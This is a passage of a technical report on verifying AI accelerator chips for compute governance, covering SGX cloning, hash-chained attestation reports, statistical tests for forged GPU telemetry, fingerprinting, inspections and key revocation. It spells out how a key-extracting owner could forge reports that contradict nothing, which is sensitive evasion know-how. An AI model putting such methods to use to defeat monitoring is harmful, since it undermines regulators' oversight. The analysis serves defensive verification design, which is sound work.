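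The team examined 72 published SGX applications and found 14 that were open to this attack. Three of the 14 used hardware counters to stop a related attack, in which the operator restores an enclave's old saved state, but the counters did not stop the operator from running two copies at once. Swami had already explained why in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (2017). He imagined two copies of one enclave that each ask for a number signed by the computer's TPM, a separate security chip. The operator gives both copies the same signed number, and both find the signature correct and continue. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) repeats the count of 14 in 72 and reports that developers still largely dismiss the problem.

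Briongos and colleagues built CloneBuster, a tool that lets enclaves detect copies of themselves. Each enclave leaves traces in the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and looks for traces left by a copy. In tests it slowed applications by at most 4 per cent and scored up to 0.999 on F1, a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But it can only find copies on the same machine, so it can't detect someone using a stolen attestation key to sign reports on another computer.

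*SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn et al., 2023) points out that the measurement in an SGX quote shows only the enclave's state when it started. An attacker can start approved software, have it load a malicious library, and still pass attestation. The paper proposes singleton enclaves, built so that nobody can reuse their attested identity, but this remedy also depends on the attestation key being safe.

Earlier defences against all attacks of this kind relied on a trusted third party, which most applications have trouble finding. Briongos and colleagues propose combining CloneBuster with hardware counters to avoid needing one. In a monitoring scheme, the verifier can already serve as the trusted party, as long as the chip's signing hardware keeps the counter and every report goes to that verifier.

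### Chaining each report to the one before

A counter records how many reports there have been but not what they contained, so a thief who can intercept the traffic may be able to hide. Milner and colleagues describe this attack on two parties who number their messages to each other. Applied to a chip, it would work as follows. The verifier and the chip have both reached 100. The thief answers the verifier's next five challenges himself, so the verifier reaches 105. He then poses as the verifier and sends five challenges to the real chip, which also reaches 105. When he withdraws, the two numbers agree, and neither side has any sign that he was there. If the chip accepts only signed challenges, the thief would also need the verifier's key, so signing them is a sensible precaution.

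A hash chain closes this gap. After each report, the chip and the verifier both compute

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, N_n, m_n)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, N_n is the verifier's nonce, m_n is the report and h_{n−1} is the result from the previous round. The chip puts h_{n−1} into report n and signs it. In the example, the verifier's chain now contains the five forged reports and the chip's chain contains the five that it sent to the thief. Both have reached 105, but their hashes differ, and the chip's next report will not match the verifier's record. The thief can't undo this, because he can't remove the forged reports from a history that the verifier has already hashed.

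Milner and colleagues also show how a genuine device can make stolen copies useless. Their example is the Common Access Card, the identity card of US defence personnel, which opens doors to sensitive areas. In their modified protocol, the card creates a new temporary key pair at each use and commits to it, so only a device with that temporary secret can complete the next use. If someone clones the card on Monday and its owner uses it on Tuesday, the clone's secret is out of date, and the system detects the clone when someone tries it on the door on Wednesday. If the clone is used first, it opens the door, but the system raises the alarm when the owner next uses the real card.

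Chaining a chip's reports in this way would limit the damage from keys stolen before enrolment. If the chain began at enrolment, a reseller's copy of the key would expire at the chip's first genuine report. Chaining would also limit how long an outsider's forgeries could go unnoticed. If the real chip reports daily and the thief sends a forged report to the same verifier, the two histories split and the verifier finds out within a day.

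Other industries use simpler versions. To detect counterfeit goods, some researchers have tag readers write a random number onto a product's radio tag at each stage of the supply chain, so that a cloned tag ends up with the wrong sequence. Milner and colleagues propose that certificate authorities add to each certificate its serial position or the hash of the previous one. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar would then have to reuse a number or break the chain, either of which the public log could expose.

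Milner and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that their card and counter protocols raise no false alarms under stated conditions. The proofs assume that a device never runs two sessions with the same partner at once, and that both sides keep their records. Real systems may not meet these conditions. If the chip loses power after updating its chain but before its report arrives, or if the verifier restores its database from yesterday's backup, the two histories will disagree even though no key was stolen. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that keeping both sides synchronised can be costly or impractical. A regulator would need a procedure for repairing a broken chain, and thieves would target that procedure because they would benefit from a reset.

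### When a forgery contradicts nothing

The results for the two kinds of theft differ sharply.

| Check | Outsider theft | Owner forgery | Honest causes to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed report during the theft | Sometimes, if the theft needs an outage after enrolment | Sometimes, but the owner can supply an excuse | Repairs, crashes, network faults |
| Impossible value | Only if the forger blunders | Only if the forger blunders | Software faults, outdated reference values |
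| One identity in two places | Yes, if one verifier sees both | Only if he uses the key on several machines | Resent messages |
| Counter | Yes, once the real chip reports again | No, if the real chip stays silent | Lost messages |
| Chained reports | Yes, once the real chip reports again | No, if the real chip stays silent | Lost messages, restored backups |

Milner and colleagues prove a limit that explains the owner column. Let state(t, X) be the pooled knowledge of a group X of observers after a history t. Suppose t includes a theft, another possible history t′ does not, and state(t, X) = state(t′, X). Any procedure the observers follow next has the same information in both cases, so if it can raise the alarm after t, it can also raise a false alarm after t′. A detector with no false alarms therefore cannot raise the alarm after t.

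Observers can detect misuse of the stolen key only if the forger makes a mistake, an honest party keeps using the key, or somebody keeps an independent record of what the chip is doing. A verifier can't count on mistakes, so it needs one of the other two. When an outsider steals the key, there is normally an honest user, because the owner's chip keeps reporting. Milner and colleagues compare the opposite case, where no honest user remains, to a thief who takes over the life of someone who has died. If the thief behaves as the dead person would have, nobody else can tell the difference.

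An owner can forge reports without leaving gaps or contradictions if he extracts the key together with the current counter and chain value, disconnects the chip and continues the series himself. He answers each nonce on time, adds one to the counter and extends the hash chain correctly, so the verifier receives the same kind of record that an honest chip would have produced. A better chain would not help, because the chain reveals forgery only when the verifier can compare two histories, and the disconnected chip cannot report the other one.

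The forger has to keep the real chip from reporting for as long as the forgery lasts. If he sells it and an honest buyer enrols it, the verifier will receive reports from two places under one identity. A regulator should therefore check every new enrolment against the chips already reporting, and share the list of those chips with allied countries. This won't help recover a chip that has gone to a buyer who never enrols it, which is the case export controls are meant to prevent.

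A licensing scheme could require the owner to keep the real chip in contact with the verifier in order to use it. The verifier would sign each new licence together with its latest chain value, and the chip would refuse any licence whose value differed from its own. If the owner replaced the chip's report with a forged one, the two values would no longer match, and the chip would reject the next licence. The chip would then be the honest party that keeps using the secret. This design is hypothetical, and it assumes that an owner who can extract a key from a chip can't disable the code that checks the licence. A regulator should not take that for granted.

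## Estimating how long statistical tests need

When an owner extracts a chip's key and continues its counter and hash chain correctly, his forged reports verify and contradict nothing. The verifier can then judge only the operating data, which the forger had to supply. Invented readings may differ slightly from genuine ones, and a statistical test can add up these differences until they justify suspicion. That may take days or decades, or it may never happen. A short formula gives a rough estimate of the time needed.

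### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose 10 per cent of genuine reports from a certain GPU model give a temperature above 60 degrees, while 14.5 per cent of a forger's reports do. The forger is then 1.45 times as likely as a real chip to send a hot report, and 0.95 times as likely to send a cooler one. Because a single report is weak evidence, the verifier keeps a running total of the natural logarithms of these ratios, adding 0.372 for each hot report and subtracting 0.051 for each cooler one. A rising total is growing evidence of forgery.

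The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method, the sequential probability ratio test, for quality control in factories. The inspector checks the total after every item and stops as soon as it crosses an upper limit (reject) or a lower limit (accept). The upper limit depends on the tolerated false-alarm rate α. When the data are genuine, the product of all the ratios averages 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that it ever reaches a million is at most one in a million. The total is the logarithm of this product, so the verifier sets its upper limit at ln(1/α), which is 13.8 for an α of one in a million.

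How fast the total climbs depends on the average evidence in each forged report, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q₁(x) ln(q₁(x) / q₀(x))

Here q₀(x) is the probability that a genuine report contains the reading x, and q₁(x) is the probability that a forged one does. In the example, D = 0.145 × 0.372 − 0.855 × 0.051, or about 0.01. If the total has to climb to ln(1/α) and rises by D per report on average, the number of reports needed is about

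n ≈ ln(1/α) / D

With α at one in a million and D at 0.01, n is about 1,380 reports, which take 3.8 years to collect at one a day or 58 days at one an hour. If the owner forges reports for 100 chips with the same generator, the verifier can add up the evidence from all of them and needs only two weeks of daily reports.

These are averages. In the temperature example, the total moves up and down a lot before reaching the limit, and the standard deviation of the waiting time is about a year and a half. Some forgers would go undetected for two years and others for more than five.

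If a reading follows a bell curve and the forger gets the spread right but the average wrong by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. A D of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an error of 0.14 standard deviations, which is 0.7 degrees for a chip temperature with a standard deviation of 5 degrees.

| D per report | Error in the average, in standard deviations | Reports needed | One chip, daily | One chip, hourly | 100 chips, daily |
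|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 14 | 2 weeks | 14 hours | 1 day |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 138 | 4.5 months | 6 days | 2 days |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1,380 | 3.8 years | 58 days | 2 weeks |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 13,800 | 38 years | 1.6 years | 4.5 months |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough | Never | Never | Never |

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) point out in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that D is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In that case, forged reports contain no evidence and the test never succeeds. The paper also proves that the formula stops working against an adversary who knows the tolerated false-alarm rate and keeps his data close enough to normal, because the delay can then grow as fast as the time between false alarms.

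The value 0.01 is an assumption, and no published study appears to have measured D for forged GPU reports. The nearest measurements are from GPUs that were about to fail. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) examined more than 1,000 GPUs in a ByteDance production cluster and calculated divergences for their readings in the eight hours before a fault. For GPU temperature, the median was 0.81, the mean was 1.79, and no case fell below 0.1. At the median, a test would need 17 reports. But a forger imitates a healthy chip, whereas nobody was hiding these faults, and even then changes in workload kept the study from separating the groups cleanly.

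### When the forgery starts partway through

Wald's test assumes that all the data come from one source. If an owner reports honestly for a year and then switches to forged reports, a simple running total is slow to detect the change. In the temperature example, each genuine report lowers the total by 0.009 on average, so after a year of daily reports it stands at about −3.3. Forged reports then take another 11 months just to bring it back to zero.

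The remedy, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is to reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), an overview of the field, explains that this procedure, called CUSUM for cumulative sum, works because the sum of the log ratios drifts down before the change and up after it. The reset keeps a long honest history from pushing the total so low that later forgery takes longer to detect.

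A verifier that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so its tolerance can instead be stated as γ, the average number of reports between false alarms on genuine data. In 1971, Gary Lorden studied the shortest possible average delay for a given γ when the change comes at the worst possible moment. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, this was the first theory of its kind, and he showed that CUSUM achieves the shortest delay as γ becomes large. The delay is about ln γ / D, which is Wald's formula with γ in place of 1/α. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives the practical rule that a limit of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ reports between false alarms.

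*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. The signals it uses change so much at that moment that D is about 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word). With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens. The difference between this delay and the 1,380 observations for chips comes mostly from D.

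Because γ is measured in reports, a verifier that asks for more frequent reports also gets more false alarms. With γ at one million, a fleet of 100,000 chips that report daily produces one false alarm every ten days. If the chips report hourly, the fleet produces 2.4 a day. Getting back to one every ten days requires raising γ to 24 million, which lengthens the hourly test from 58 days to 71.

### When the assumptions fail

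The formula assumes that each report is independent of the last, but real readings aren't. A chip that runs hot at noon will probably still be hot at one o'clock, so the second reading adds little evidence. Suppose each hourly reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily with time. When testing for an error in the average, 19 such readings contain only as much evidence as one independent reading, so the hourly test takes three years instead of 58 days. Daily readings are almost independent, and the daily test takes 4.4 years instead of 3.8. Asking for 24 times as many reports would therefore cut the wait by only a third.

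A verifier that ignores the correlation will also accuse honest owners, because it will count one hot afternoon as several pieces of evidence. Errors make this problem worse than temperatures do. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that a single GPU produced 99 per cent of one type of memory error on Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. In one case the error persisted for 17 days and filled the logs with more than a million duplicate entries.

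Correlations between readings can also help the verifier. Temperature follows power draw, and power draw follows the chip's workload, so a forger has to get the relations between readings right as well as the individual readings. A test that examines whole sequences of reports can have a larger D than one that treats each reading separately.

Pooling works only if the verifier pools the right chips. If the owner forges reports for ten chips out of 100, those ten raise the pooled total by 0.1 a day while the 90 genuine chips lower it by about 0.8, so the total never reaches the limit. A regulator can group chips by owner, site or purchase date, but it has to guess which group a forger would have used. Chips in one building also share cooling and often work on the same job, so their readings rise and fall together. As a result, 100 such chips may provide far less evidence than 100 independent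 ones.

The verifier also needs to know what forged data look like, which it usually won't. In the bell-curve case, suppose it designs the test for forged averages that are too high by a certain amount. If the real error is half that amount, the total doesn't drift. If the forged averages are too low, the total falls and the test fails completely.

One answer is to test many forger models at once. Testing 1,000 of them raises the limit by ln 1,000, or 6.9, which lengthens the daily test from 3.8 years to 5.7. That is a fairly modest increase, but one of the models has to be nearly right. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) instead designs a single CUSUM test for the least favourable pair of distributions within a stated range. This test generally performs worse than one built on the correct distributions, but the paper gives an upper bound on how much longer it can take.

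A wrong model of genuine data causes a different problem, because the verifier loses control of its false-alarm rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of AI training in a site's electricity use and sets its alarm threshold with simulated data. The paper acknowledges that its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if a real site resembles the simulation, so it advises a verifier to calibrate on the site's own records from periods without training. That is good advice if the owner was honest at the start, but if the owner forged reports from the day of enrolment, the verifier would calibrate its test on forged data and later forgeries would look normal.

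Baseline failure rates also change when the reports are honest. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that the rate in Meta's research clusters varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug and a few servers with bad network links raised it for a while. New health checks also made the rate appear to rise by revealing faults that had probably been there all along.

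### Failures that never happen

A forger who sends only healthy readings makes a different mistake. Real chips break down, and a large fleet that never loses one becomes harder to believe each month. If N chips each fail at a rate of r per year, independently of each other, the chance that none fails in t years is

P = e^(−Nrt)

Suppose r is 5 per cent. The chance that 1,000 genuine chips have no failure drops to 1 per cent after 34 days. For ten chips, the same drop takes just over nine years, probably longer than the chips will be in use.

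This test also adds up weak evidence. Each chip adds 0.05 a year, or 0.00014 a day, to the total, and the limit is ln 100, or 4.6. One genuine failure would end the test, because the suspicion is that the forger's chips never fail.

Published failure rates differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because they count different things. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) counts GPUs that Delta's staff replaced. It reports four replacements among 448 A100s in 895 days, or about 0.4 per cent a year, and two among 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8 per cent a year. With so few replacements, the uncertainty is large. The H100 figure is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent a year.

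The often-quoted figure of 9 per cent a year comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which calculated it from the training of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, GPU faults interrupted the training 148 times and faults in the GPUs' memory interrupted it 72 times. Some of those GPUs may have worked again after a reset. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPU memory, faulty GPU computation and other faults inside the GPU caused about 32 per cent of them. If each server held eight GPUs, that is roughly 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year.

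| Rate | What it counts | Per GPU per year | 1,000 chips with none become implausible after | 10 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Failures | 5% | 34 days | 9 years |
| Cui and colleagues, A100 | Replaced GPUs | 0.4% | 15 months | 126 years |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | Replaced GPUs | 0.8% | 7 months | 56 years |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from GPU faults | About 3% | 51 days | 14 years |
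| Tom's Hardware | Interruptions from GPU faults | 9% | 19 days | 5 years |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | Uncorrectable memory errors | 10% | 17 days | 5 years |

The last row is the most useful for a verifier. H100s on Delta had one uncorrectable memory error per 88,768 GPU-hours, 12 times their replacement rate. If the signed reports include error counts, the verifier can run the test on errors and finish sooner.

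It could also use errors from the GPU's memory management unit, which occurred about once per 1,200 GPU-hours on the same H100s. Ten chips that reported none for 24 days would look suspicious. But these errors often come from faulty programs that try to use memory they shouldn't, so an owner with well-tested software could truthfully report far fewer.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher figures from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month. These rates may include failures of servers and parts other than GPUs, so a verifier should not apply them to single chips.

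Failure rates also depend on age. Errors on Delta were about ten times as frequent during the testing phase as in normal operation. A newly delivered fleet with no failures is therefore more suspicious than an old one with none, unless the tests were completed at the factory.

The 34-day estimate also assumes that every site has the same failure rate, which the Meta figures make doubtful. Suppose that rates average 5 per cent but follow an exponential distribution, with many sites well below the average and a few far above it. Some honest sites would then have almost no failures, and the chance of an honest site having none among 1,000 chips would fall to 1 per cent only after two years. A regulator that accused an owner on day 34 could easily be accusing an honest one whose data centre is unusually well run.

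The test is also weak because the forger decides what his reports show, so he can add a failure as easily as leave one out. But a failed GPU leaves evidence outside the reports, such as a warranty claim or the dead card itself, which an inspector could ask to see.

### How many alarms an office can handle

If a million chips each report once a day and a test wrongly flags one genuine report in 10,000, the office receives about 100 false alarms a day. If ten of the chips send forged reports and the test flags all of them, only about one alarm in 11 is correct.

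Testing each reading in a health report separately multiplies the false alarms. ByteDance's telemetry has 54 monitoring fields, so a verifier that tested each one at the same error rate could receive 5,400 false alarms a day.

For tests that accumulate evidence, the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. At a D of 0.01, a CUSUM test with γ at 10,000 needs about 920 reports, and one with γ at a million needs 1,380. The stricter test takes 50 per cent longer but cuts the false alarms from 100 a day to one. A verifier that judges each report by itself can also reduce false alarms by a factor of 100, but it would then almost never detect a forger whose readings are only slightly wrong.

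Some false alarms would come from real faults, since a chip with a failing fan or bad memory sends unusual readings. If 9 per cent of a million chips have a GPU fault each year, that is about 250 a day, and at the replacement rate for H100s it is still more than 20. Operators of GPU clusters already face this kind of load. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of early signs of GPU failure, compares each GPU with its own baseline and evaluates its warnings under an alert budget, which fixes in advance how many alerts are acceptable. A monitoring office could likewise decide how many alarms its staff can investigate each day, set γ to match and use the formula to calculate how long a forger would go undetected. If the answer is ten years, the office needs better data, because lowering the threshold would produce more false alarms than its staff could investigate.

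### Telling one GPU from another

The verifier would be in a much better position if each chip's data had a distinctive pattern. Several studies from 2026 suggest that individual GPUs differ, but their evidence comes from special measurement programs, not from the routine readings in a health report.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measured how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach a shared memory cache. Two L40 GPUs had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. But the pattern across processing units differed, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the two chips, and a classifier told them apart every time, even after the researchers removed the difference in averages. Two GPUs are a very small sample.

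A fingerprint is only useful if it stays the same. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* kept one GPU fully busy while varying how much memory was in use, and found that its timing pattern hardly changed, with correlations above 0.9998 between measurements in a single run. The paper compared two GPUs of different models, so it relies on earlier work for the claim that GPUs of the same model can be told apart. Its measurements also don't show whether a fingerprint survives two years of heat and wear. Tee and Happel, who identified 24 H200s by making their processing units race, list ageing, transport, restarts and temperature among the things still to test.

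Other signals cannot tell individual GPUs apart. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examined tiny rounding differences in GPU arithmetic, which identify the GPU model but are the same for every chip of that model. A verifier could use them to detect an ordinary server presented as an H100, but not to detect that one H100 has replaced another.

None of these studies identified a chip by its ordinary temperature or power readings. Individual chips probably do differ in those readings, but a rack's position in the cooling system and its workload could easily hide the differences.

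### Spotting invented readings

Realistic synthetic data already exist for legitimate reasons, because grid planners and data-centre designers need to know how much power an AI site will draw before it is built. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes a model trained on measured power data from A100 and H100 servers running language models. Given a pattern of user requests, the model generates a power reading for every quarter of a second. For most set-ups, the median error in total energy was below 5 per cent, and the fluctuations over time resembled the measured ones.

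If a chip's daily energy use varied by 10 per cent and the forged average was 5 per cent off, D would be 0.125 and a daily test would need 111 reports. Wilkins and colleagues could measure their model's 5 per cent error because they knew which requests the server had handled. A distant verifier doesn't know that, so it can't tell 5 per cent more energy from a slightly busier day. The effective D is therefore smaller, perhaps much smaller. On the other hand, the Wilkins model produces only power readings, and a forger of health reports would also need temperatures and error counts that fit them.

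Research on detecting synthetic time series has begun only recently, and the results are mixed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series* (2025) covers models that forecast a series step by step, feeding their own output back in. Its hypothesis is that the model's uncertainty falls steadily during the forecast, which doesn't happen with real data. A detector based on this idea outperformed existing methods on 32 datasets, but it needs access to the generating model's internals, which a regulator would probably not have.

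*Detecting Diffusion-Generated Time Series Under Generator Shift* (2026) considers the more realistic case of an unknown generator. One method runs the suspect series through a generative model and measures the reconstruction error, which is expected to be smaller for machine-made data. This can work for images because general-purpose image generators exist to compare with, but there is no such generator for time series. When the data came from an unfamiliar generator, the errors for real and synthetic series were indistinguishable. This is the most discouraging result of the group for a monitoring scheme, because an owner would choose his own generator and keep it secret.

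The verifier may still benefit when a forger uses one generator heavily. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) added artificial heart recordings to the real ones used to train a program that detects disease. Adding 10 or 50 per cent as much artificial data as real data improved the program. Larger amounts worked less well, and the paper suggests that generated data may then amplify repeated patterns or other traces of the generator. The study did not test forgery detection, so this is only a hint that pooling could help, because 100 chips with readings from one source may resemble each other in ways that real chips do not.

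*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) publishes detailed GPU power measurements from fine-tuning and running language models, together with the settings that produced them. Both a regulator and a forger could use such data to model genuine behaviour.

### What a real chip lets a forger copy

A forger who still holds a real GPU of the right model can report its actual temperatures, clock speeds and power draw. D is therefore close to zero for everything that chips of that model have in common, and the rest of D depends on which chip he holds.

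If the registered chip is in another country and the forger has a different chip of the same model, he can copy the model's typical readings but not the missing chip's individual traits. The verifier can check for a change in those traits, such as how warm the chip runs at a given power, but only if it collected honest reports before the switch. This test is weak because a new fan or a move to another rack can cause the same change. If the forger uses one real chip's readings for many identities, their reports may resemble each other more than reports from separate chips would.

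A forger who holds the registered chip is hiding how it is used, not where it is. The reported identity and condition are genuine, so every fingerprint will match. Only the usage figures are false, and an independent electricity meter might expose them.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) checked a desktop GPU's power readings against a smart plug during 49 workloads, with the two clocks matching to within half a second. In a data centre, the meter covers thousands of GPUs at once. If an owner reports 100 absent chips as drawing 700 watts each, the meter will read 70 kilowatts less than the reports imply. At a site that uses 20 megawatts, that is 0.35 per cent, and the verifier would have to know the rest of the load more accurately than that to detect the gap.

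A fingerprint challenge would detect a substituted chip far faster than any test of routine readings. If a challenge wrongly rejects the right chip one time in 100 and wrongly accepts another chip one time in 100, and the errors are independent between challenges, D is about 4.5 per challenge. The verifier then needs about three challenges to reach the same one-in-a-million limit that took 1,380 temperature reports.

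The time-consuming step happens at the factory, because each challenge in Tee and Happel's scheme uses up one seed recorded before sale. Daily challenges for five years would need about 1,830 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in their test, and 2.9 seconds per run, recording them would take nearly 12 hours for each GPU. Weekly challenges would need less than two hours of recording, and three of them would still detect a substituted chip within a month.

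## Confirming a forgery, revoking the key and restoring trust

Fingerprint challenges and statistical tests can give a verifier good reason to suspect a forgery. Before accusing an owner or asking the manufacturer to revoke a key, the verifier needs evidence that the owner can't explain away, and getting it usually requires someone to inspect the chip in person.

### Visiting the chip

An empty slot confirms a forgery if the verifier is still receiving reports from the chip that should be in it. If the slot is occupied, the inspector still has to verify the chip's identity, and she can't rely on a printed serial number. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers put stickers with serial numbers on replica servers. She first disconnects the server from every network so that it can't relay her challenge to a machine elsewhere. Then she sends the chip a fresh nonce from her own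 laptop and checks the signature.

A correct signature shows that the device in front of the inspector holds the key. If someone has copied the key, that device could be a cheap decoy, so the supervised attestation also needs a test that can't be passed with the key alone. The inspector could give the GPU a heavy calculation with a known answer and a time limit, which rules out an ordinary computer. The fingerprint challenges that Tee and Happel propose might also rule out another GPU of the same model, if someone recorded the chip's responses before it was sold.

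The chip's history can also expose a forgery. If its hardware keeps the counter and hash chain described earlier, their values should match the verifier's record. Reports that the owner signed outside the chip would appear in the verifier's record but not in the chip's. The owner could hide the mismatch only by writing the false history into the hardware, which is probably harder than reading a key out of it.

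When the suspect is an outsider, the honest owner can help with a simpler test. She unplugs the chip for a day while the verifier keeps sending challenges. Any valid answer proves that a copy of the key exists. A lack of answers proves little, because the thief may not be using the key that day.

No inspection can prove that a key is still secret. KU Leuven (2025) warned that someone with access to a server's motherboard can carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving any trace. Opening a GPU package would probably leave marks, but a theft through a software flaw might not. An inspector who finds the right chip in the right place has shown that the owner isn't hiding it, but the owner could still have copied its key for later use.

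### How many chips to inspect

A verifier can also inspect chips at random, without waiting for suspicion. Suppose K chips out of a fleet of N are missing and the inspector picks n chips at random. The chance that she finds none of the missing ones is about

P = (1 − K/N)ⁿ

If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing and she inspects 300, P is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, so she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The formula treats each pick as independent. The exact figure, given that she never picks the same chip twice, is 95.3 per cent.

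| Missing chips out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

For a large fleet, the number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the fleet's size. With 1 per cent missing, about 300 inspections are enough for 10,000 chips or for a million. But if a smuggler takes ten chips from a fleet of 10,000, 300 inspections would probably not detect the loss.

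The sample must be drawn at random from all the chips, which makes travel expensive. Suppose the 10,000 chips are spread evenly over 50 sites and all 100 missing chips belong to one of them. A random sample of 300 would send inspectors to nearly every site. If the office saved on travel by choosing five sites at random and checking 60 chips at each, it would have only a one in ten chance of visiting the site with the missing chips. The office must also keep the selection secret until the inspectors arrive, or an owner could borrow chips from another site for the day.

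If a team can check 15 chips a day, including travel, 300 inspections take 20 working days. Waiting for patterns in the reports takes far longer unless the forgeries are crude. With the small error assumed earlier, a test on one chip's daily reports needs 3.8 years on average. Even the first correct alarm from the 100 tests would probably take more than a year, and honest chips would have set off several false alarms by then.

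Inspection works equally well against skilled and clumsy forgers because it doesn't depend on the data they invent. But it covers only a few chips on a single day, whereas the tests run on every report. A monitoring office could send some inspectors to sites whose reports raise alarms and choose the remaining visits at random, so that an owner whose reports raise no alarm could still be inspected.

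### Getting verifiers to refuse the key

Once an inspector or a contradiction in the reports has confirmed the forgery, verifiers should stop accepting the key. If an outsider stole it, they have no reason to wait. If the owner is the suspect, the inspection should come first, because revoking the key would warn him. Until then, the regulator can discount his reports without telling him.

Intel's system for per-chip keys uses a revocation list, a file of certificate serial numbers that Intel signs and publishes. The verifier downloads it and looks up the serial number of the certificate in each quote. The lookup is fast. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) found that checking a similar list added less than a millisecond in a prototype. A single forged quote is enough to identify which certificate to revoke, since every quote includes the processor's certificate.

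The time to reject is the time from learning that a key was stolen until verifiers refuse its signatures. The best-documented example is the bot that produced false quotes after TEE.fail. The researchers published their attack on 28 October 2025. Intel later told verifiers to make sure they had refreshed their copy of the list after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after publication.

Intel had known about the method of attack for much longer. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers told Intel in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August. CyberInsider also puts the notifications between April and August. Intel therefore acted 193 to 222 days after it was told, depending on the day in April. But neither report gives the date when Intel learned which processor's key the bot used. Intel acted within 12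 days if it learned that only when the bot appeared, but took more than six months if the researchers had identified the processor in the spring.

The 12 days also apply only to verifiers that downloaded the new list, and the bot's sample tool was still using an old copy. A verifier's time to reject is the issuer's delay plus the time until the verifier next refreshes its copy. One that refreshes monthly could accept forged reports for up to 42 days after publication. With daily check-ins, that would be up to 42 forged reports for each chip whose key the thief holds.

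NVIDIA's verifier avoids this problem by querying an NVIDIA service about the certificates at each check, so it doesn't rely on an old copy. If the service is unreachable, the check fails or the verifier has to skip it.

A regulator can start rejecting a chip's reports within a few minutes by removing the chip from its registry. Sakurai makes a similar argument for companies that run their own machines. He gives each organisation its own revocation list because the manufacturer can't revoke a key until it receives a report and has time to act. The manufacturer's list is still needed to protect cloud customers and others who don't see the regulator's registry.

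### What it costs to revoke a group key

Revocation is slower and takes more computation with EPID, Intel's older group-signature scheme, because a signature contains no serial number to look up. Each signature instead includes B and K = Bᶠ, where f is secret. *SGX.Fail* describes how Intel can publish a private key on a list if the whole key has leaked. The verifier then calculates Bᶠ for every leaked f and rejects the signature if any result equals K.

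If Intel has only a forged signature and not the key behind it, it can list that signature's B and K instead. Every honest processor in the group must then attach a proof, for each listed pair, that its own f did not produce it. The proof does not reveal f. As a last resort, Intel can revoke the whole group, which also cuts off every honest machine in it.

*SGX.Fail* tested Intel's own library with lists of different lengths. Each listed signature added about 5 milliseconds to signing and 3 milliseconds to verification, and each listed key added 0.4 milliseconds to verification alone. The work grows in proportion to the length of the list, so the paper estimates that an attacker could stall attestation for a group. With 720,000 listed signatures, signing would take about an hour. The $36 million mentioned earlier is the price of that many cheap processors.

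That estimate applies to one group and assumes that Intel uses the slower list. If Intel had the keys themselves, the same number of entries would add about five minutes to verification and no time to signing. But the attacker might not have to buy the processors. *SGX.Fail* suggests that a virus could collect the keys, or that volunteers could run an extraction program for a small fee. Intel could rescue the uncompromised processors by moving them to a new group, but this needs a firmware update that takes months to reach everyone.

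With per-chip certificates, a longer revocation list doesn't slow down signing. Most of the burden falls on the owner of the revoked chip, who may be the victim of the theft. NVIDIA burns the device identity key into the GPU, so the owner can't simply replace a stolen one. A regulator should decide in advance how such a GPU can keep operating lawfully, perhaps with more frequent inspections. Otherwise an honest owner who discovers a theft has a reason not to report it.

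### Closing the flaw

A revocation list can only include keys known to be stolen. When researchers publish a flaw, a thief could have copied the key of any vulnerable machine, and nobody can tell which keys, if any, were copied. Intel therefore uses TCB recovery, which replaces the keys of all affected machines.

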